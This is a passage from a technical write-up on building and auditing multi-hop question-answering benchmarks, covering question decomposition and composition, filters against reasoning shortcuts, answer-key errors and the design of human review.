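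Other questions have no first answer to find. As Min and colleagues point out, HotpotQA's "bridge" label describes how a question was collected. The worker saw two linked paragraphs but could use the link in any way. Yang and colleagues sorted 100 of their HotpotQA questions by the reasoning required, and 65 were answerable multi-hop questions other than comparisons. Of these, 42 required the reader to find the bridge entity before taking the next step, six used the bridge entity without mentioning it, and two needed more than two facts. The other 15 (23%) were intersection questions, a smaller share than the three in ten that Min and colleagues' sample suggests.

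The *Stories USA* question splits into two sub-questions that ask for the same actor and comedian, one naming the film and the other "The Office". The answer to one isn't needed for the other, and both should have the original answer as their key. Suppose the gold paragraphs are the articles on the film and the actor. What the title rules return depends on an accident of how Wikipedia's editors wrote them:

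- If only the film's paragraph names the actor, the program picks the actor. The key is right, and it is the same for both sub-questions.
- If only the actor's paragraph names the film, the program picks "Stories USA" as the answer to a question that begins with "Stories USA".
- If each names the other, the program rejects both titles, the film because it is in the question and the actor because he is the answer. The bridge entity stays unidentified.

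It would be safer to determine the question type first and, for an intersection question, use the original answer for both sub-questions. That answer would be correct but might not be the only correct one, since more than one actor and comedian appeared in "The Office".

The title rules can also partly repair a bad split. In the question about Marine Air Control Group 28, the splitter left out the step to the unit's base, Marine Corps Air Station Cherry Point. The base's name is the title of a gold paragraph, so the program finds it and writes it into the second sub-question, which then correctly asks for the city where the air station is. The first sub-question is still "Which Marine Air Control Group 28?", and the reviewer has to rewrite it.

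MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, another multi-hop dataset, store their intermediate answers, so a program doesn't have to guess them. In *ConRAG*, Bänziger, Laguna and colleagues (2026) checked these chains of answers against the texts that should support them, testing for each link whether all the words of both names occur in the document. At least one link failed in 312 of 2,066 MuSiQue questions (15%) and in 95 of 6,785 2WikiMultiHopQA questions (1.4%). Many of these failures may be differences in naming rather than false answers, because the test compares only words.

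### Changing a question so that its answer can be computed

Geva, Wolfson and Berant (2021), in *Break, Perturb, Build*, compute answers or have a model work them out. Their method, BPB, makes altered versions of a question to test whether a model that answers the original can also answer close variants. It has four steps:

1. A language model, trained on about 23,800 examples from Break, writes the question as QDMR steps.
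2. A rule changes one of the steps or adds a new one.
3. A second model, trained in the opposite direction, turns the changed steps back into a question.
4. A program computes the new answer. If it can't, it may still be able to work out a condition that the answer must meet.

There are six rules:

| Rule | Change | Example | Source of the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppendBool | Adds a yes/no comparison to a question with a numeric answer | A league "started with how many teams?" becomes "started with more than two teams?" | The original key |
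| ReplaceArith | Swaps a sum and a difference | How many more speakers Hindi has than Kannada becomes how many they have in total | Two numbers in the text |
| ReplaceBool | Turns "both" into "neither" | Whether two plant groups both include tree-like plants becomes whether neither does | The original key |
| ReplaceComp | Reverses a comparison | Which group is smaller becomes which is larger | The candidate that was not the key |
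| ChangeLast | Makes the last step a calculation or a yes/no test | Which of two galleries opened first becomes how many years lay between them | Usually the step-by-step evaluator |
| PruneStep | Removes a step, and any others that are no longer needed | The adult population "excluding seniors" becomes the adult population | The step-by-step evaluator |

PruneStep comes closest to producing sub-questions. If it removes the last step of the Guns N' Roses question, the question about the movie remains.

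For AppendBool, the program compares the key with a number made from it by adding or subtracting 1, 2 or 3, or by multiplying or dividing by one of them. If the league started with eight teams, the key to "more than six?" is "yes".

ReplaceArith is harder because the program has only the original answer, not the numbers used to calculate it. In an invented example, the original answer is 13 and the text contains 34 and 21. Their difference is 13, so the new answer is their sum, 55. If the text also contains 20 and 7, whose difference is 13 too, the program can't determine which pair to use and discards the item. It also discards items whose original answer is below 10, because such an answer may come from counting things in the text.

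ReplaceBool works only if the original answer is "yes". If both statements are true, the answer to the "neither" question must be "no". But if the answer to the "both" question is "no", one statement could still be true, so the answer to the "neither" question is undetermined. Every answer computed this way is therefore "no", and a model that always answers "no" would get all of these items right.

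### Answering step by step

When no such shortcut applies, an evaluator answers the changed steps in order. A reading model, trained on SQuAD and a set of yes/no questions, answers any step that requires the text. Ordinary code handles steps that involve numbers or sets. Each answer replaces the reference to it in later steps. For the two galleries, the model finds the founding years and the code subtracts one from the other.

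Geva and colleagues discard an item if the model's answer has the wrong type for the next step, such as a name where the program needs a number to subtract. They also discard answers of more than eight words, and kinds of step that often gave bad answers when they checked the output by hand. These include "project" steps with non-numeric answers, such as finding a player's team. HotpotQA's second hops are often of this kind, so anyone using the evaluator for sub-questions would have to discard many of them or accept worse answers. For a final step, they could simply take the answer from the original key.

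The type check catches impossible answers but misses wrong answers of the right type. If the model mistakes the year a gallery moved for the year it opened, the subtraction still works, and the evaluation set gains a plausible but wrong reference answer.

For some questions, the program can't compute the answer but can constrain it. BPB has four such constraints: the answer must be a number, be yes or no, be at least as large as the original answer, or be no larger than it. For instance, the total number of Hindi and Kannada speakers can't be smaller than the difference between the two groups. An answer that violates a constraint is wrong, though a wrong answer can also satisfy it. Geva and colleagues produced 3,323 constraints for DROP, 550 for HotpotQA and 56 for IIRC, a dataset whose questions need information from linked articles. For HotpotQA, 26% of the constraints covered questions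 for which BPB had produced no complete item.

More recent datasets use stronger models and have people handle the parts that are hard for models. For *CogQA*, the dataset in *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o answered each sub-question and o4-mini, a reasoning model, answered it again. One person compared the two answers and supplied the right one where necessary. The dataset has 570 questions with 3,402 sub-question items. Comparing two models helps identify the answers most likely to be wrong, but it can't reveal an error when both make the same mistake. In *MoNaCo* (2025), workers answer the simple steps of questions that may need dozens of documents, and a program derives the follow-up questions and combines the answers. For example, to find out whether people in Midwestern US states support same-sex marriage more than people in the Deep South, the workers look up facts such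 as which states belong to each region.

### How many BPB items were valid

Geva and colleagues ran BPB on the development sets of all three datasets. Crowd workers then checked a sample, and an item counted as valid if at least two of three workers approved it.

| | DROP | HotpotQA | IIRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions generated | 65,675 | 10,541 | 3,119 |
| Questions that received an answer | 61,231 | 8,488 | 2,450 |
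| Share of answers from the evaluator | 5.8% | 61.8% | 22.5% |
| Items checked | 1,235 | 1,325 | 559 |
| Share of checked items that were valid | 85% | 89% | 90.3% |

The sampling makes DROP's items look the worst, even though few of their answers came from the evaluator. Geva and colleagues checked similar numbers of items for each rule, however common the rule was. AppendBool made 92% of the DROP items, and 97.2% of those were valid, but its items make up only a fifth of the sample. Weighting each rule by its real frequency gives about 96% valid items for DROP and 95% for IIRC.

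The rates for single rules are more useful to someone building a set:

| Rule | Valid on DROP | Valid on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| AppendBool | 97.2% | 98% |
| ReplaceBool | – | 97.6% |
| ReplaceComp | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| PruneStep | 82.4% | 85.8% |
| ReplaceArith | 79.6% | – |
| ChangeLast | 55.1% | 84.5% |

Nearly all items are valid when their yes/no answer follows from the original answer key. Fewer ReplaceArith items are valid, because the program has to guess which numbers the question refers to. For PruneStep and ChangeLast, validity depends mostly on the reading model. Sub-questions are most like PruneStep items, one in seven of which was invalid on HotpotQA. A current model would surely answer more of the steps correctly than the 2021 model, but would have the same trouble with steps with two valid answers.

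### Scores on checked and unchecked items

Geva and colleagues also measured how much the invalid items change a model's score. They compared the items that workers had approved with a random, unchecked sample that had the same mix of rules. READER, a model based on BERT, was trained on HotpotQA. TASE has added parts for arithmetic and counting, and Geva and colleagues trained separate copies on DROP and IIRC. The scores are F1:

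| Model and dataset | Original questions | Approved items | Unchecked items |
|---|---|---|---|
| READER, HotpotQA | 82.2 | 58.1 | 54.5 |
| TASE, DROP | 83.5 | 65.9 | 57.3 |
| TASE, IIRC | 69.9 | 45.0 | 41.2 |

On HotpotQA, READER scores 27.7 points lower on the unchecked items than on the original questions, but bad items account for only 3.6 of those points. On DROP, they account for 8.6 of 26.2 points, about a third. The IIRC scores varied by four or five points between training runs, so the difference there could be chance. Geva and colleagues conclude that unchecked sets are good enough to show whether a model is robust to such changes.

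That is reasonable when the drop is this large. Using an unchecked set to rank two models that differ by three points would be risky, especially if they react differently to garbled questions. Even the direction of a result can be wrong for a single rule. Models did worse on unchecked ChangeLast items from DROP and HotpotQA than on the original questions, but better on the items that workers had approved. The result reversed on HotpotQA even though 84.5% of its ChangeLast items were valid.

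### How errors from the two stages combine

An item can have a bad sub-question, a bad answer or both. In this table, an answer is "right" if it correctly answers the sub-question as worded:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound sub-question | Usable. "Which movie stars Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York Police detective?" – *End of Days* | The question looks fine, and only the text reveals the error. "Which member of Mother Love Bone died just before the release of 'Apple'?" – Mother Love Bone |
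| Faulty sub-question | The item looks fine and the text confirms it. "Which film actress is Ethel Houbiers the French voice of?" – Salma Hayek | The fault is often obvious. "Which Marine Air Control Group 28?" – Marine Corps Air Station Cherry Point |

BPB's results allow a rough estimate of how common each combination is. Geva and colleagues examined the QDMR steps behind 30 valid and 30 invalid items for each rule. On HotpotQA, the steps were right for 92.7% of the valid items and for 82.9% of the invalid ones. Combined with the 89% of items that were valid, this gives the following shares of all items:

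| | Workers judged the item valid | Workers judged it invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Steps right | 82.5% | 9.1% |
| Steps wrong | 6.5% | 1.9% |

Most invalid items came from a correct decomposition, so the error must have occurred later, when the program changed the steps, worded the question or found the answer. Stronger models have probably made decomposition errors even rarer. In Liao and colleagues' assessment, every sub-question was valid for 76 of the 82 questions that the model split.

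The lower left cell is more worrying for a set of sub-questions. The steps were wrong in about 8.4% of items, and workers still approved the result in roughly three-quarters of those cases. They weren't necessarily careless, because a wrong decomposition can still lead to a good question with a correct answer, which is all BPB requires. In a set of sub-questions, each one must also be a step of its original question, so a reviewer who compares only the question with its answer will accept some items that don't belong.

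Underspecified sub-questions are the hardest case. The original question about Ethel Houbiers, a voice actress, asks which "Mexican and American film actress" she is the French voice of. Her paragraph names two actresses, Penélope Cruz and Salma Hayek. If the split separates the nationality from the rest, the remaining sub-question is "Which film actress is Ethel Houbiers the French voice of?", and both names are correct. The program's title rule returns Salma Hayek. A reviewer who looks up that answer finds a sentence confirming it and has no reason to keep reading for a second answer. The reviewer has also just read the original question and may supply the missing nationality without noticing. A reviewer who notices the omission should restore the nationality in the sub-question and keep the answer key, which isn't wrong.

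A second model can help here, but not reliably. If it answers "Penélope Cruz", the disagreement reveals a problem, but if it answers "Salma Hayek", the item passes. If both answers were equally likely and the models were independent, one model would miss half of these items and three would miss an eighth. Real models aren't independent, and they may well all give the more famous name or the one that comes first.

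In the finished set, a model that answers "Penélope Cruz" is marked wrong. In Min and colleagues' test with people, 3 of 50 questions had a first sub-question with several right answers. If 6% of a set's items have this problem, and a model gives a valid answer other than the recorded one half the time, about 3% of the items will be wrongly counted as failures.

### Wrong answers inherited from the source

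The second sub-answer is copied from the HotpotQA answer key, so any error in the key carries over. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, looked for errors in 250 HotpotQA questions. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. Six questions had a wrong key. They removed another 66 as badly written, mostly because the questions were too open-ended for anyone to list all the acceptable answers. These counts are minimums, because a question with a faulty key would escape inspection if every model gave the same answer as the key.

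Six of the 250 questions (2.4%) had a wrong answer key. At that rate, 1,000 items would contain about 24 faulty second sub-answers before any review, though with a sample this small the number could be anywhere from about 10 to 50. This fits Min and colleagues' earlier finding of wrong or ambiguous answers in 4 of 100 questions. The 66 badly written questions (26%) are also a problem for the splitting stage, because vague questions rarely split into precise sub-questions.

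One of the six questions asks in which river a large African bovine bathes in the Mwabvi Wildlife Reserve. Its answer key is "Buffalo", but the correct answer is the Mwabvi river. The title rules find the right bridge entity, "African buffalo", and the second sub-question sensibly asks for the river, but the program copies "Buffalo" as the answer to that sub-question.

Inherited keys can also conflict with keys from titles. The full HotpotQA answer to the Ethel Houbiers question is "Salma Hayek Pinault", while the article's title is "Salma Hayek". If a program uses one of these keys for each half of the question, a model that answers "Salma Hayek" both times gets one exact match and one failure. Vendrow and colleagues solved this by storing a list of acceptable answers for each question.

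Such errors account for most of the mistakes that strong models appear to make. Vendrow and colleagues attribute 91% of the errors that models made on the original HotpotQA questions to the benchmark itself. On the 184 questions that remained after cleaning, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors. If an answer from a model this strong is marked wrong on an uncleaned set, the tester should suspect the answer key first.

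Other audits have found different kinds of fault:

- *SAFE* (2026) used a language model to check whether the paragraphs support each reasoning step. It flagged 2,376 of HotpotQA's 90,447 training questions (2.6%), for reasons such as a missing relation, an ambiguous name or incomplete supporting facts. These are the model's judgements, and a flagged question can still have a correct final answer.
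- *XHotpotQA* (2026), a translated version of HotpotQA, lacks 230 of its 23,066 intended questions. Fifty of those correspond to source records with a blank sentence or with a supporting fact that points past the end of its paragraph. The conversion left these records out instead of flagging them.
- *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) revised a set of questions about long documents and changed 106 of its 1,082 annotations, 64 of them in the answer. In 38 cases the question needed fixing. One asked for a company's "total debt", although the filing listed several kinds of borrowing and the person who wrote the key had silently decided which to include.

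A reviewer can find an error like "Buffalo" fairly easily by comparing the key with the gold paragraphs, and Tang and colleagues had their reviewers remove questions with wrong keys before looking at the sub-questions. If a wrong key slips through, it is used to score both the whole question and the second sub-question, so a model that correctly answers "the Mwabvi river" is marked wrong on both. The item then drops out of the sub-question failure rate, which counts only multi-hop questions that the model got right. A wrong bridge entity instead adds a false failure to that rate. A model that correctly names Andrew Wood and then Malfunkshun gets credit for the whole question, but its first answer is marked wrong because the key is "Mother Love Bone".

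## Composing questions from simple ones, with automatic filters

Composition is the reverse of decomposition. A program joins simple questions with known answers into a multi-hop question. Suppose one simple question has the answer *End of Days*, and another asks in what year Guns N' Roses did a promo for *End of Days*. If the program replaces the film's name in the second question with the description from the first, it produces the multi-hop question that Tang and colleagues started from.

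Composing questions from simple ones makes the sub-answers more reliable. The source dataset already stores the bridge entity as the answer to a simple question, so the program doesn't have to infer it from the paragraph titles. But the joined question may be clumsy, because it didn't come from someone who wanted to know the answer, and a model may be able to answer the last simple question without the earlier ones.

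*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) describes the second risk with a calculation. Suppose a model answers each step correctly with probability p, and can answer the last step without the earlier ones with probability r. The probability of getting all k steps right is at most pᵏ, while the shortcut succeeds with probability r however many steps there are. If p is 0.9 and r is 0.7, the full route is better for three steps (0.73) but not for four (0.66), so adding steps doesn't protect against shortcuts. Trivedi and colleagues wanted questions for which r is smaller than pᵏ.

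### How MuSiQue pairs simple questions

Trivedi and colleagues took simple questions from five Wikipedia-based datasets, including SQuAD. Each question came with a paragraph and an answer. Errors accumulate when questions are joined. If 3% of the simple questions are faulty, about 11% of four-step questions contain at least one fault (1 − 0.97⁴). So they first removed questions that none of five trained models could answer even in part, and questions whose answer wasn't in the paragraph.

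Two questions can then form a pair if they meet three conditions:

- The answer to the first question is a named entity that also appears in the second question.
- The answer to the second question doesn't appear in the first.
- The two questions come from different paragraphs.

The two *End of Days* questions meet all three. Different things can share a name, so each pair also had to pass three automatic checks that both mentions referred to the same thing. The first compared the type of entity, the second compared the top results of a Wikipedia search, and the third linked each mention to an article. People later rejected only 8% of the pairs.

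The program builds longer questions by linking pairs, in six shapes with two to four steps. Some shapes branch. For example, the answers to two simple questions are McDonald's, the source of the term "McDonaldization", and England, where Horndean is. Both answers are needed to form the third question, which is when the first McDonald's opened in England.

A simple question can appear in up to 100 multi-hop questions, so one wrong answer could spoil 100 items. But the stored final answers are mostly sound. Bänziger and colleagues looked for unsupported links in 2,066 MuSiQue questions and found the final answer missing from its document in only 6. The problem was usually the starting entity (163 questions) or a bridge entity (186).

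### The filters against skipped steps

A pair also had to pass two tests. In the first, models tried to answer the first question, q₁, without its paragraph. In the second, the program blanked out the first answer, a₁, in the second question and gave the models its gold paragraph along with nine distractors. With M for the model's answer and C for the paragraphs, the conditions are:

M(q₁) ≠ a₁

M(q₂ with a₁ blanked out, C) ≠ a₂

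In practice, "not equal" meant a low F1 score. Trivedi and colleagues kept a first question if the average F1 of two models was below 0.5. They kept a second question if it was at most 0.25, or at most 0.75 when the models also failed to identify the right paragraph consistently. They chose these thresholds by reading a few of the models' answers. The filters kept 74.5% of the first questions but only 26.5% of the second questions.

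The *End of Days* pair would almost certainly have failed this filter. With the film's name blanked out, the second question is "What year did Guns N Roses perform a promo for ___?" A model can still answer 1999 from the paragraph about the band's song, as one of Tang and colleagues' systems probably did. This filter would exclude such an item from a composed set, whereas a decomposed set keeps it.

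A less specific question can remove such a shortcut. In an example from Trivedi and colleagues, a HotpotQA question asks for the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*, and the paragraphs mention only one person known for a satirical novel. If the question asked only for a novel by that author, and the paragraphs mentioned three authors with well-known novels, the reader would have to identify the author first.

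The program also chose distractors that make shortcuts harder. Each MuSiQue question comes with 20 paragraphs. The program found the distractors among them by searching for the words of the simple questions, leaving out the intermediate answers. It searched only paragraphs that belonged to other simple questions, so that the gold paragraphs wouldn't stand out.

### Writing the joined question

Trivedi and colleagues tried out 100 workers on Mechanical Turk and chose 17 to write the final wording. The workers saw the simple questions and their paragraphs, confirmed that each bridge entity was the same in both places, and wrote one question that used all the information. They earned 25 cents for a two-step question, 40 cents for three steps and 60 cents for four. The whole set of 24,814 questions cost about $11,000.

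Long chains are hard to put into natural English, even for a person. Answering one MuSiQue question requires identifying the woman who brought Louis XVI style to the court, then her mother, then the city where the mother died, and finally when Napoleon occupied that city. The same workers, given the same instructions, scored 78.0 F1 on MuSiQue and 84.5 on HotpotQA. Questions with more steps also tend to be more ambiguous. *MARCH* (2025) used several language models to label MuSiQue's training questions, and those labelled ambiguous averaged 2.44 steps, compared with 2.07 for the others.

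A model can now write the joined questions, and a second model can check them. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, a model checks each joined question by splitting it back into simple ones. For example, a question about the continent in which Louis Joseph held citizenship must split into one question about his country (France) and one about that country's continent (Europe). Questions that pass this check can still be unpleasant to read.

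### Did the filters work?

Like Min and colleagues before them, Trivedi and colleagues trained a model that could read only one paragraph. They tested it on HotpotQA and on several versions of MuSiQue:

| Test set | F1 of the single-paragraph model |
|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 64.8 |
| MuSiQue | 32.0 |
| MuSiQue without the filters against skipped steps | 59.2 |
| MuSiQue with 10 paragraphs and distractors from all of Wikipedia | 42.5 |
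| MuSiQue with a random split into training and test questions | 85.1 |

The model scores half as high on MuSiQue as on HotpotQA, but only partly because of the filters. With distractors chosen from all of Wikipedia, as in HotpotQA, it scores 42.5, so about ten points of the difference come from MuSiQue's harder paragraphs. Wording may also explain some of the 27-point difference between MuSiQue and the unfiltered set, since a language model worded the unfiltered questions and people worded MuSiQue's, but the difference is too large for wording alone to explain.

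The last row shows a danger of reusing simple questions. After a random split, the training and test sets share many of them, and a model can memorise the answers. Another model, given the paragraphs but not the question, scored 69.5 on the randomly split version and 3.4 on the real one. Trivedi and colleagues avoided this by ensuring that no simple question, answer or gold paragraph in the training set also appeared in the test set.

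MuSiQue's protection has weakened since then. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested three 2026 models on 790 MuSiQue questions, then removed the gold paragraphs one at a time. When a model had answered correctly with the full text, removing a gold paragraph made it fail only 27.4% of the time. The figure for HotpotQA was 16.6%, but that test removed only the supporting sentences, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

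Memory explains part of this. On a sample of 73 questions, Tao and colleagues replaced the names with invented ones and spread some of the facts over two sentences, and the failure rate rose from 23.3% to 57.9%. They then added false chains of facts that led to other answers, and the rate rose to 91.3%. In their example, a man's son and nephew each wrote a manuscript, and the manuscripts are in different museums. Both chains end in a museum, so the model has to work out which relative the question means.

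Seven of the sample's original 80 questions turned out to be faulty. There may have been more, because Tao and colleagues looked only at questions that at most two of nine models answered correctly. Five of the faults were already in the simple questions or their keys. For example, one question asks which county borders Bancroft's county, and there are several. Joining the questions caused or worsened the other two faults. One four-step question is incomprehensible, and another asks for the child of Mahmoud Mirza's father. The key is Ahmad Shah Qajar, but all nine models answered "Mahmoud Mirza", which is also correct.

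### WebDetective: a chain of links and three tests

*Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) introduces WebDetective, a set of 200 questions for models that search Wikipedia. The set avoids clumsy wording by leaving simple questions unchanged and making their answers harder to reach.

Take the question "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?", whose answer is Graham Cornes. If Kane's article links to Graham's, this takes one step. The program removes that link and searches Wikipedia for the shortest remaining path between the two articles. It then extracts the sentence behind each link on the path:

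- e₁: Kane Cornes has a brother, Chad Cornes.
- e₂: Chad's stepmother is Nicole Cornes.
- e₃: Nicole's husband is Graham Cornes.

Together, these sentences allow a reader to infer the answer. Most paths between two articles are useless for this purpose. A path through two people's universities, for instance, doesn't help with a question about family. WebDetective's builders therefore tested each chain with a large language model, Qwen3-235B. If q is the question, a the answer, E the full set of evidence sentences and M the model's answer, the tests are:

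1. The model fails without evidence: M(q) ≠ a
2. The model succeeds with all the evidence: M(q, E) = a
3. The model fails if any one sentence is missing: M(q, E ∖ {eᵢ}) ≠ a for every i from 1 to n

The second is a test of sufficiency and the third a test of necessity. A chain of n sentences takes n + 2 runs, which makes five for this one:

| Run | Evidence given | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
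| Test 1 | None | Any answer except Graham Cornes |
| Test 2 | e₁, e₂, e₃ | Graham Cornes |
| Test 3, without e₁ | e₂, e₃ | Any answer except Graham Cornes |
| Test 3, without e₂ | e₁, e₃ | Any answer except Graham Cornes |
| Test 3, without e₃ | e₁, e₂ | Any answer except Graham Cornes |

Models answer the finished questions using a modified copy of Wikipedia, which hides each name in the chain until the model has opened the previous article. A model therefore can't find Graham by searching for pages that mention both him and Kane.

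### What each test can miss

Test 1 shows only that Qwen3 didn't give the right name when asked, and other models may give it. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B answered 24% of the finished questions correctly but had the complete chain, through searching or from memory, for only 16%, so it must have answered at least 8% without the full chain. A tester can rerun test 1 on every model under evaluation and report separately the questions for which that model gives the right name.

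Test 2 can pass a chain that doesn't prove the answer. A stepmother's husband is usually the father, but she may have remarried, and two brothers may share only a mother. In the Cornes chain, a model could also pick Graham as the father by elimination, since the only other people are Kane's brother and a woman. Human reviewers rejected more than half of the surviving questions, often because the chain had a logical gap or didn't address the question.

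Test 3 can be too strict or too weak. Without e₁, nothing connects Kane to the others, but a model may still guess correctly because he shares a surname with Graham. The program will then discard a sound item. Without e₃, Graham's name doesn't appear, so the run mostly repeats test 1.

The opposite error, counting a sentence as necessary when it isn't, is harder to notice. It can happen when the model fails for a reason unrelated to the missing sentence. The model may decline to answer because the text looks incomplete, misread something, or write the name in a form that the program doesn't recognise. If a model can answer correctly without a certain sentence 80% of the time, a single run has a one-in-five chance of marking that sentence as necessary.

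Repeating the run reduces this error. *FaithRL* (2026), which removes evidence from questions to make them unanswerable, has a model try each one 32 times and discards the question if any attempt succeeds. It also never removes the document for the first step, because the question often names the entity involved and a model can easily guess what is missing. However, more attempts make it more likely that a lucky guess will discard a good question. A model with a 5% chance of guessing the answer on each attempt will succeed at least once in 32 independent attempts 81% of the time. If the questions had four answer options, random guessing would eliminate almost all of them.

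Repetition doesn't help if a model always declines to answer a shortened text. For that, a builder needs a control, such as the one Tao and colleagues used. They removed background text, B, of about the same length as the evidence and checked that the model still succeeded:

M(q, C ∖ B) = a

On MuSiQue, the three models averaged 87.4% with the full text and 87.3% after this removal, so the deletion itself had almost no effect. WebDetective's tests use only the linking sentences, so there is no background to remove. A builder who wanted this control would first have to add unrelated sentences.

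Finally, test 3 covers only the sentences in the chain, and the rest of Wikipedia may contain another route to the answer. One WebDetective question asks which compilation album includes the song "Loneliness of a Middle Distance Runner". The intended path goes through the single on which the song first appeared as a B-side, but a model can also find the album in the discography of the band, Belle and Sebastian. WebDetective rightly gives credit for this route, but a sub-question about the single would then test a fact the model didn't need.

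### Omanic: four steps and a difficulty filter

*Omanic* extends two-step MuSiQue questions to four steps. A program looks up their answers in Wikidata5M, a large database of facts such as "Bernard Shaw, country of citizenship, Ireland". Claude Sonnet 4.5 turns the facts the program finds into new simple questions and joins them to the original ones. At least one step must involve a calculation. Every simple question also gets three wrong options, and the options for the last step are also used for the whole question.

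The example on *Omanic*'s dataset page has these steps:

1. Who is the author of *Candida*? George Bernard Shaw
2. What is his country of citizenship? Ireland
3. How many different three-member committees can seven candidates form? 35
4. Which political party in Ireland was founded 35 years before 1968? Fine Gael

The joined question is which party in the country of citizenship of the author of *Candida* was founded as many years before 1968 as there are possible committees. The question is artificial, but each step has its own known correct answer.

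Omanic has three permitted shapes, each with a rule about which answers must appear in which later questions. In a "chain", every question after the first contains the previous answer. In a "bridge", the second question contains the first answer, and the fourth contains the second and third. A program can check these rules by matching text, and would have found that the dataset page mislabels this item as a chain. The committee question doesn't mention Ireland, so the item is a bridge.

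An item can follow the rules and still allow shortcuts. All four options for the last step are Irish parties, so a model that sees them can answer without using Shaw or his citizenship, by calculating 35, subtracting it from 1968 and choosing the party that dates from 1933. MuSiQue's second filter would detect this if the program blanked out "Ireland" and showed the model the options. Step 2's options include both "Ireland" and "United Kingdom", which is also a problem because Shaw was born in Dublin when Ireland was part of the United Kingdom.

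Omanic's automatic filter measures difficulty but doesn't test whether each step is necessary. Four small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, answer each question, and the filter drops the question if two or more get it right. This removed 3,415 questions (25%) and left 10,296 as training data.

If the models saw the four options, guessing alone could explain a result like this. The chance that at least two of four random guesses are right is:

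1 − 0.75⁴ − 4 × 0.25 × 0.75³ ≈ 0.26

That is close to the share the filter removed. One of the four models, Qwen3-8B, scored 25.65% on Omanic's multiple-choice evaluation set when it answered directly, which is no better than chance. A filter of this kind should either hide the options or require the models to answer correctly several times with the options in different orders.

A difficulty filter also keeps questions with a wrong answer key, because a model that answers them correctly won't match the key. Suppose 5% of the questions have a wrong key and no model gives the wrong answer listed there. If the filter removes a quarter of the questions, all of the removed questions are sound, and the share with a wrong key rises to 6.7%. MuSiQue's first filter instead removed simple questions that no model could answer, so it probably lost some hard but valid questions along with the faulty ones.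 WebDetective's second test is a better safeguard because a strong model has to reach the stored answer from the evidence.

### When to decompose and when to compose

| | Decomposition | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the whole question | As a person wrote it | Often stilted, especially with three or more steps |
| Sub-questions | Fragments that may need repair | Already written |
| Intermediate answers | Guessed from titles or supplied by a model | Stored with the simple questions |
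| Whether every step is necessary | Unknown until someone tests it | Tested, but only against particular models |
| Number of steps | Fixed by the source question | The builder's choice |
| What to check first | The bridge entity and lost conditions | Second valid answers and readability |

Decomposition is the better choice for finding out how models reach their answers on an existing benchmark. It leaves the original questions and their published scores unchanged, and it keeps the questions with shortcuts, which are the ones of interest. It also suits questions that people really ask, which are hard to replace because realistic questions with many steps are difficult to collect, according to the University of Pennsylvania blog post on MoNaCo. One MoNaCo question, about how often women lead political parties in Europe, takes the equivalent of 719 Wikipedia pages to answer.

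Composition is better when the intermediate answers have to be right, when the test needs more than two steps, or when the builder wants to use recent or invented facts that models can't have memorised. It doesn't necessarily cost more. Writers would charge $250 for 1,000 two-step questions at MuSiQue's rates, and $400 to split 1,000 questions at Break's rate, though the filters need many more candidates to start with.

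To test reasoning over given texts, a builder could also start from MuSiQue's stored steps, replace the names with invented ones and add false trails, as Tao and colleagues did. The three models still answered between 68.5% and 83.5% of the rebuilt questions correctly, and they now failed 94.4% of the time when a piece of evidence was removed.

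## The human check: what reviewers see, decide and miss

Each candidate item a reviewer sees consists of a question, two sub-questions and three answers, any of which may be wrong. Reviewers can only catch faults that are visible on the screen, so what the builder shows them matters as much as who does the reviewing.

### How Tang and colleagues reviewed their items

In Tang and colleagues' check, the annotator saw everything except the distractors. The annotator first removed single-hop questions and questions with a wrong answer key, then corrected the rest to make sure that the sub-questions were grammatical and true to the original and that both answers were valid.

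This order is sensible, because correcting an item's grammar is pointless if its final answer is wrong. But the checks differ a lot in difficulty. Anyone can see at a glance that "Which movie starring Arnold Schwarzenegger …?" lacks a verb. An annotator can confirm that an answer is valid by finding one sentence that supports it, but has to read everything to confirm that no other answer is valid. The protocol doesn't ask for that second check, so an annotator could follow it faithfully and still approve the Ethel Houbiers item, for which two actresses are valid answers.

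The first filter can let through questions that don't need two hops, because the need for a second hop depends partly on the distractors, which the annotator didn't see. Going by Min and colleagues' hand count, a careful annotator given only the gold paragraphs would keep 62 of 100 bridge questions, but more than half of those would have a shortcut for a model given all ten paragraphs.

This does little harm in a test for skipped steps, but it would matter to someone who wants a set where every question requires two steps.

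Tang and colleagues don't report how many annotators took part, who they were, or whether a second person looked at any item. They also don't report how often annotators agreed, how many items were discarded or corrected, or how long the work took. The correction rate is the most important omission. If the annotators had to correct 10% of the items, another builder might skip the review for a rough comparison of models. If they had to correct 60%, the program would be producing little more than first drafts.

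The annotators approved answer keys like "City of Angles (film)". Reviewers need to know how the program will mark answers, or they will approve keys that are correct but unusable.

### Correcting items or only rejecting them

Reviewers who can only accept or reject items work quickly, and their decisions are easy to compare. But rejection wastes items with small faults, such as the wrong verb form in the *End of Days* question. Rejecting every clumsy item probably also skews the set toward short, regular questions, because the splitter makes the worst fragments out of long or unusual ones.

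Correction keeps those items in the set, but it adds new text that nobody has checked. For example, the stored answer to "Which Marine Air Control Group 28?" is the air station at Cherry Point. A reviewer might rewrite the question as "Where is Marine Air Control Group 28?", which is grammatical and fits the stored answer, but the name of the city would then also be correct. "At which air station is Marine Air Control Group 28?" would have been safer.

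Someone other than the corrector should recheck corrected items. It also helps to store the original version and the reason for the change. If most corrections concern missing verbs, for example, the builder can improve the splitting rules.

A yes-or-no choice doesn't suit a reviewer who isn't sure. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026), a paper about labelled data in education research, proposes that annotators record their confidence along with the label. For sub-questions, a "not sure" button would send the item to a second reviewer, which is more useful than having the first one guess.

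### Showing the answer or hiding it

Reviewers who can see the answer only have to confirm it. If they answer blind first, a mismatch with the key is a sign that something is wrong. Min and colleagues had people answer the sub-questions without seeing the original question, which exposed such faults even in questions that had been split by hand.

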